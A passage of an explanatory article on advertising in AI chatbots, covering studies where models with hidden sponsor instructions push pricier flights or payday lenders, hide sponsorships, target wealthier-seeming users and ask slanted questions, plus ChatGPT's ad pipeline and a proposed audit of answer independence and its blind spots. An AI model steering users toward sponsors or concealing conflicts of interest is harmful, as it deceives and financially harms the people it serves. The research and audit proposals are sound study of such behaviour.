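| Chatbot, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change how often people picked sponsored books, but the rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

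Few people noticed the bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, though those who did usually named the right books. The accuracy score counts anyone who reported no bias as zero.

With the warning and labels, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not treat the chatbot's arguments as sales talk. People can skip a labelled search result, but here the same chatbot also described all the alternatives. It gave each sponsored book about 67 more words than each of the others. It praised nearly all the sponsored books, so praise did little to explain who was persuaded. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to its rivals or described them flatly. Tailoring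 the pitch to the person's tastes was the only form of promotion clearly associated with people choosing the sponsored book. These are correlations, because the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation.

A platform may also have a reason to keep advertising labels discreet. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted an AI less when a product they had asked for carried an advertising label, because the label made the AI seem less neutral.

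After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. When they then learned which books were sponsored and chose again, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by three in the neutral chatbot group. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

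This is evidence against the idea that persuasion simply leaves people with things they don't want. But persuasion had little chance to do harm in this experiment, because the chatbot's sponsored books came from the five closest matches to what the person had asked for, and nobody had to pay more for one. The result may not hold when a sponsor charges twice as much for the same thing.

### How models treat a sponsor's interest

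Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested that case on 23 models from seven families. Each model played a travel company's booking assistant. Its hidden instructions named sponsoring airlines and encouraged it to favour them, but did not require it to. A user asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

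The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often when details such as the user's occupation suggested wealth (64% of the time on average) than when they suggested hardship (49%). The higher fare bought wealthy users nothing extra, though it would hurt them less than it would hurt poorer users. An assistant that stores a user's occupation could use it to find a fare they can afford, or to judge how much they can be overcharged.

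Wu and colleagues also tested what happened when a user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so more than 80% of the time. The researchers detected no false statements about the flights, but when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in about 65% of cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models most likely to recommend the cheaper flight, yet it almost never disclosed a sponsorship.

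In the most serious test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The model was instructed to promote them when the user's benefit required it. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of trials, so a model can follow a sponsorship instruction in general and still refuse when following it would cause harm.

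Many models moved towards the user's interest when instructed to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually moved away from it, often recommending the expensive flight more than 90% of the time.

Users may have more success. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten models that anybody can download, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. Recommendations of the sponsored flight fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the downloadable models, and from 53.0% to zero in the two OpenAI models.

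The paper's title credits the table, but the request also included a rule for choosing a flight. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table worked nearly as well, with rates of 2.4% and 6.5%. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without that rule. The method is useful when the user is choosing on price and already suspects a problem, but someone choosing a course or a pension may not be able to state what they want as a simple rule.

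In the repeat experiments, the downloadable models promoted payday lenders in 95.8% of trials and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers did not test their request on payday lending. They argue that people in distress are in no position to compare offers, which leaves the model's safety training as the only protection. A table of borrowing costs might still help some of these people.

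The exact percentages in this research are less certain than the general pattern. Maier and colleagues counted promotion of payday lenders by searching for names and phrases, so a reply that warned against such loans would also count. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the figure by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish an error that small. For the flights, three AI judges read the same replies and put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47%, 65% and 71%. In the team's first attempt the rate was 4.7%, because one judge kept running out of space before giving its verdict.

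In all these experiments, the model that wrote the answer was told who the sponsors were. This is realistic for a shop's or travel agent's own chatbot, but OpenAI says ChatGPT works differently. The results therefore show why answers need to be kept separate from advertising, not that ChatGPT's answers are biased. They also suggest that ordinary quality tests would not reveal a failure of that separation. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), chatbots instructed to work personalised ads into their replies scored only about 2% lower on some standard tests.

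### How an advertisement reaches a ChatGPT user

In January 2026, before it showed any ads, OpenAI published five principles for advertising. Ads should support the company's mission by widening access. They should not influence answers, which OpenAI says it optimises for helpfulness to the user. Advertisers should not see conversations. Users should control how their data is used and have a way to avoid ads. The company should put trust and user experience above revenue, and should not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

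The second principle depends on how the software is built. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the stages, and OpenAI's help pages for users and advertisers add details.

When a user of ChatGPT's free plan asks which headphones to buy, ChatGPT writes its answer without access to the ads. Meanwhile, separate software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses them to search an index of ads. Advertisers can influence the matching with "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations where their product might be relevant, but a hint doesn't guarantee that an ad will be placed.

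A language model trained for the purpose, separate from the one that writes the answer, then reads the conversation and picks candidate ads. Further checks estimate how relevant each ad is and how likely the user is to engage with it. Filters remove duplicates, ads that break OpenAI's policies and ads whose campaigns have spent their budgets.

An auction decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, it is a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". The guide gives no formula, but in the textbook version the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score:

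Score = bid × relevance

The ad with the highest score (bid times relevance) wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. If an electronics chain bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and a seller of refurbished headphones bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, their scores are 2.0 and 2.4. The refurbisher wins and pays $2.50 a click (2.0 ÷ 0.8). A user who wants to save money therefore sees the more suitable ad, even though the chain bid more.

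A relevant ad may still not benefit the user. An expensive loan, for example, may be highly relevant to somebody short of money. OpenAI accepts some financial advertisers if they meet its eligibility rules, so users depend on those rules as well as on the auction. The company has also changed how it describes the ranking. At the February launch, it said that if several advertisers matched, it would show the most relevant first. Its October help page also lists bids as a factor.

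After the auction, a final check can block an ad that is unsuitable or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and ChatGPT displays the labelled ad below its reply. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. If the advertising software fails, the answer arrives as usual.

Advertisers can pay for views or clicks, or have the system target people likely to take an action such as buying. OpenAI learns whether a sale followed from a "pixel" (code on the advertiser's website) and from sales reports that the advertiser's own computers can send. Advertisers see totals for views, clicks, spending and sales.

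Information therefore flows from the conversation, including ChatGPT's own replies, to the ad, but not normally in the other direction. ChatGPT has no access to an ad by default, but a user can select "Ask ChatGPT" to share it and ask questions. If ChatGPT is set to refer to past chats, it can draw on that conversation later, so the ad can become part of the context for future answers. OpenAI says, however, that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's replies about the ad.

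### Which personal data the ads use

Published accounts of what data ChatGPT uses for ads seem to contradict each other, mainly because the rules vary by country and user settings.

| User | What can influence the choice of ad |
|---|---|
| Free or Go plan outside the EEA and Switzerland, ad personalisation on | Current chat, general location and language, past behaviour with ads, and past chats and memory if the user allows them |
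| The same plans and places, ad personalisation off | Current chat, general location and language |
| Free or Go plan in the EEA or Switzerland, before personalised ads are available | Current chat, general location and type of device |
| Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | No ads |

For example, Pogorelec (2026) reported in August, in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, that ChatGPT's memories were not used for ads, "at least not yet", but OpenAI's help page allows for their use. Both can be true if Pogorelec was describing the European terms, which seems likely from the date and the details.

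OpenAI says it will ask for consent before personalising ads in the EEA and Switzerland. EcomCrew's *ChatGPT Ads Launch in 31 European Markets on August 24* contrasts this with other advertising platforms, some of which target people without asking first, claiming a "legitimate interest". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries*, Europeans who refuse will still see ads based on the current session and their approximate location. The consent exception in OpenAI's help page doesn't name the UK, where ads also began in August.

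Even with personalisation off, an ad can draw on something private that the user has just typed, because OpenAI still uses the current chat to choose ads unless it concerns an excluded sensitive topic, such as health. OpenAI shows no ads in Temporary Chats or to users it believes are under 18. In the US, advertisers can also reach people who have not logged in, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

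### The size of the business, and what rivals do

By October 2026, ChatGPT's ads had reached 89 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. Both figures project a short period over twelve months, and the holiday season is one of the best times of year for advertisers. Even so, the business had at least doubled since August, and as it grows, the company gives up more money by keeping a promise that limits advertising.

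In January, Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app, but it does sell them alongside other AI-written text. Maier and colleagues note that Google extended ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Microsoft had added ads to its Bing chatbot in March 2023, according to press reports cited in *Sponsored Question Answering* (2024).

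Meta has less need to put ads next to its assistant's replies, because the conversations already help it target ads elsewhere. Even if advertisers had no influence on the answers, the assistant would still make money for Meta by getting people to reveal what they want.

Anthropic's ad-free policy for Claude removes the conflict more thoroughly than separating ads from answers does, because there is no advertiser to please. But Anthropic still wants to keep subscribers, and it could abandon the policy if it needed the money.

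### A test of answer independence

OpenAI's promise is precise enough to test. Let q be the user's question, u everything the assistant knows about the user, and s the set of ads on offer. A language model can answer the same question in different ways, so the test has to compare probabilities and not single answers. Answers are independent of the ads if, for any two sets of ads s and s′:

P(answer | q, u, s) = P(answer | q, u, s′)

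For the same user and question, changing the ads must not change how likely any answer is. Holding the user (u) fixed keeps ordinary personalisation from being counted as bias.

To run the test, an auditor would create many accounts with the same invented history, which might include a note that the user is trying to spend less. The platform would randomly assign each account a set of ads that included Brand A, a set that included Brand B, or no ads. Each account would then ask which headphones to buy, and the auditor would compare how often the answers named each brand, in what order, and at what price. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest also counting the caveats and words given to each product, because a persuasive assistant may influence users more by neglecting the alternatives than by praising the sponsor.

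An auditor needs many answers to detect a small bias. Suppose the assistant recommends Brand A in 20% of answers when Brand A isn't advertising. If advertising raised this to 40%, the auditor would need about 80 answers with advertising and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If advertising raised it only to 25%, the auditor would need about 1,100 of each. Someone checking answers by hand could easily miss a five-point bias, but across a billion users it could move a lot of money.

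Outsiders could run a limited test of whether advertising changes ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI lets businesses buy ads through a self-service system, so an auditor could buy ads, switch the campaign on and off at random times, and ask ChatGPT the same questions throughout. This would show whether a small advertiser's spending changed the answers, but not whether a large advertiser had a private arrangement with OpenAI. Comparing free accounts with ad-free subscriptions would be less informative, because the plans may also differ in models and features.

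*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar comparison for travel assistants. In each pair of trials, the same simulated traveller considered the same package of flights and hotels. In one trial, the traveller saw a recommendation written by a language model that had been given information about the travel company's commissions. In the other, the traveller saw only a factual description. Another language model scored how each text affected the traveller's impressions, and a fixed formula turned those scores into a decision to accept or decline the package.

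With one reading model, the sales message led to 7.7 more acceptances per 100 pairs. With another, the increase was 3.5 per 100, which was not statistically significant in the original 143 pairs. A larger set of 270 pairs showed a significant increase of about 3 per 100.

These figures show that the method can detect steering, but they do not estimate how much steering real travellers face. The travellers were simulated, and Liu selected packages close to the point where the formula would change its decision, so a small push had an unusually large effect. The comparison also does not separate the influence of commissions from that of lively writing, which might win more acceptances than a bare list of facts even if its author knew nothing about commissions. A cleaner comparison for ChatGPT would change only the ads and keep everything about the assistant the same.

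Liu points out that when a new version of an assistant sells more holidays, the company can't tell from the sales figures it already collects whether the assistant is finding better matches or pushing worse ones. Companies need a separate measure of whether the recommendation suited the traveller.

### What the test would miss

An assistant could pass the independence test and still serve advertisers, because the test only detects answers that change with the ads on offer.

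The test's most important gap is that it can't detect the effects of training on commercial results. Suppose a company rewarded its model whenever a conversation led to a click on an ad. The model might learn to suggest buying new headphones instead of replacing the ear pads, since people who plan to repair something click on fewer ads. It would do this whichever brands were advertising, even on a day with no ads. Every group in the test would get the same slanted answer, so the test would find no difference. Subscribers who pay to avoid ads could also get that answer if they used the same model.

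OpenAI says it optimises answers for helpfulness, which rules out training on a commercial signal if the company keeps to it. To check this, an auditor would have to see the data and scores used in training, and how the company chose which version to release. Another approach would be to train two copies of a model, one with the commercial signal and one without, and compare their advice, but only the company could do that at full scale.

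An assistant can also influence a choice through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, the rival is better on another quality, and the two have equal battery life. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

| | First user | Second user |
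|---|---|---|
| Importance of comfort | 22% | 68% |
| Importance of battery life | 10% | 10% |
| Importance of the quality not mentioned | 68% | 22% |
| Honest answer to the question | Comfort | Comfort |
| Value of the sponsored pair | 0.525 | 0.801 |
| Value of the rival pair | 0.760 | 0.530 |

Both users give the same honest answer, and a separate program with no information about sponsors recommends the comfortable pair to both. This suits the second user but not the first, who cares most about something the assistant never asked about. The two transcripts are identical, so nobody reading them could tell which user got bad advice.

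Li then tried this in 40 simulated cases covering four kinds of product. After neutral questions, the recommending program chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the model asking the questions had instructions to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, this rose to 70%. The slanted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. An AI judge examined 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, but noted that the questions left out an important trade-off.

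In the same study, a milder instruction, that the platform would benefit from one product but the model should stay helpful, changed none of the choices. The users were simulated and their preferences invented, and Li does not claim that any company asks slanted questions. The study shows that keeping sponsors' names away from the part of the system that makes the recommendation is not enough if another part has access to them.

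How much the independence test would catch depends on where in the conversation it starts. If the auditor supplies a finished conversation and compares only the final recommendations, the test misses the slanted question because it is already in the context. If the auditor replays the conversation from the first message, the test could show that the assistant asks different questions when different sponsors are present. Even a full replay would miss a general habit of asking about needs that advertisers can meet. For example, an assistant that always asks what someone is saving for, whichever ads are on offer, would pass the test while still collecting information useful for selling ads.

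Varying a platform's own ads would also not reveal sponsorship in the outside services that assistants increasingly rely on. An assistant may ask a shopping service for suitable headphones and pass on the results. If that service ranks products by payment, the assistant can report the results faithfully and still give the user a sponsored recommendation. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside services that supply ads to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. A test would have to vary the sponsors of those services too, and include what an agent buys as well as what it writes.

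An advertiser can also talk to the user directly. OpenAI's help page says that people may be able to message an advertiser through an ad, and that the advertiser sees only those messages. Answer independence covers ChatGPT's replies, not the advertiser's. If a company answers with its own sales chatbot, the user is in much the same position as the people in Salvi and colleagues' persuasion groups, except that the user has chosen to talk to a seller. A screen that clearly distinguishes the seller from the assistant may help users keep that in mind, but labels did little to protect people in the experiment.

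### Outside checks

There appears to be no published outside audit of whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of its ads. Salvi, Wu, Maier and their colleagues themselves gave models sponsorship instructions and did not test ChatGPT's live advertising system. Liu reports that no company has published a measurement of how far its assistant's recommendations steer users against their interests. Liu also reports that regulators in several jurisdictions forbid such manipulation without saying how to measure it.

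The public evidence therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. The company describes its separate models and software in specific terms, and a deliberate breach would involve enough engineers that exposure would be a real risk. But its report that ads had no effect on consumer trust is weak evidence of independence, because a platform could bend its answers a good deal before surveys of trust or satisfaction showed it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, people who talked to a persuasive chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, and most noticed no bias.

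Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of models' hidden instructions and behaviour, and possibly a legal requirement to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals. A duty of loyalty would also give courts a reason to ask for the training records. For the randomised part of an audit, the platform would have to let auditors control which ads compete in the auction. The auditors could use test accounts with invented histories, so the platform would not have to hand over anyone's conversations.
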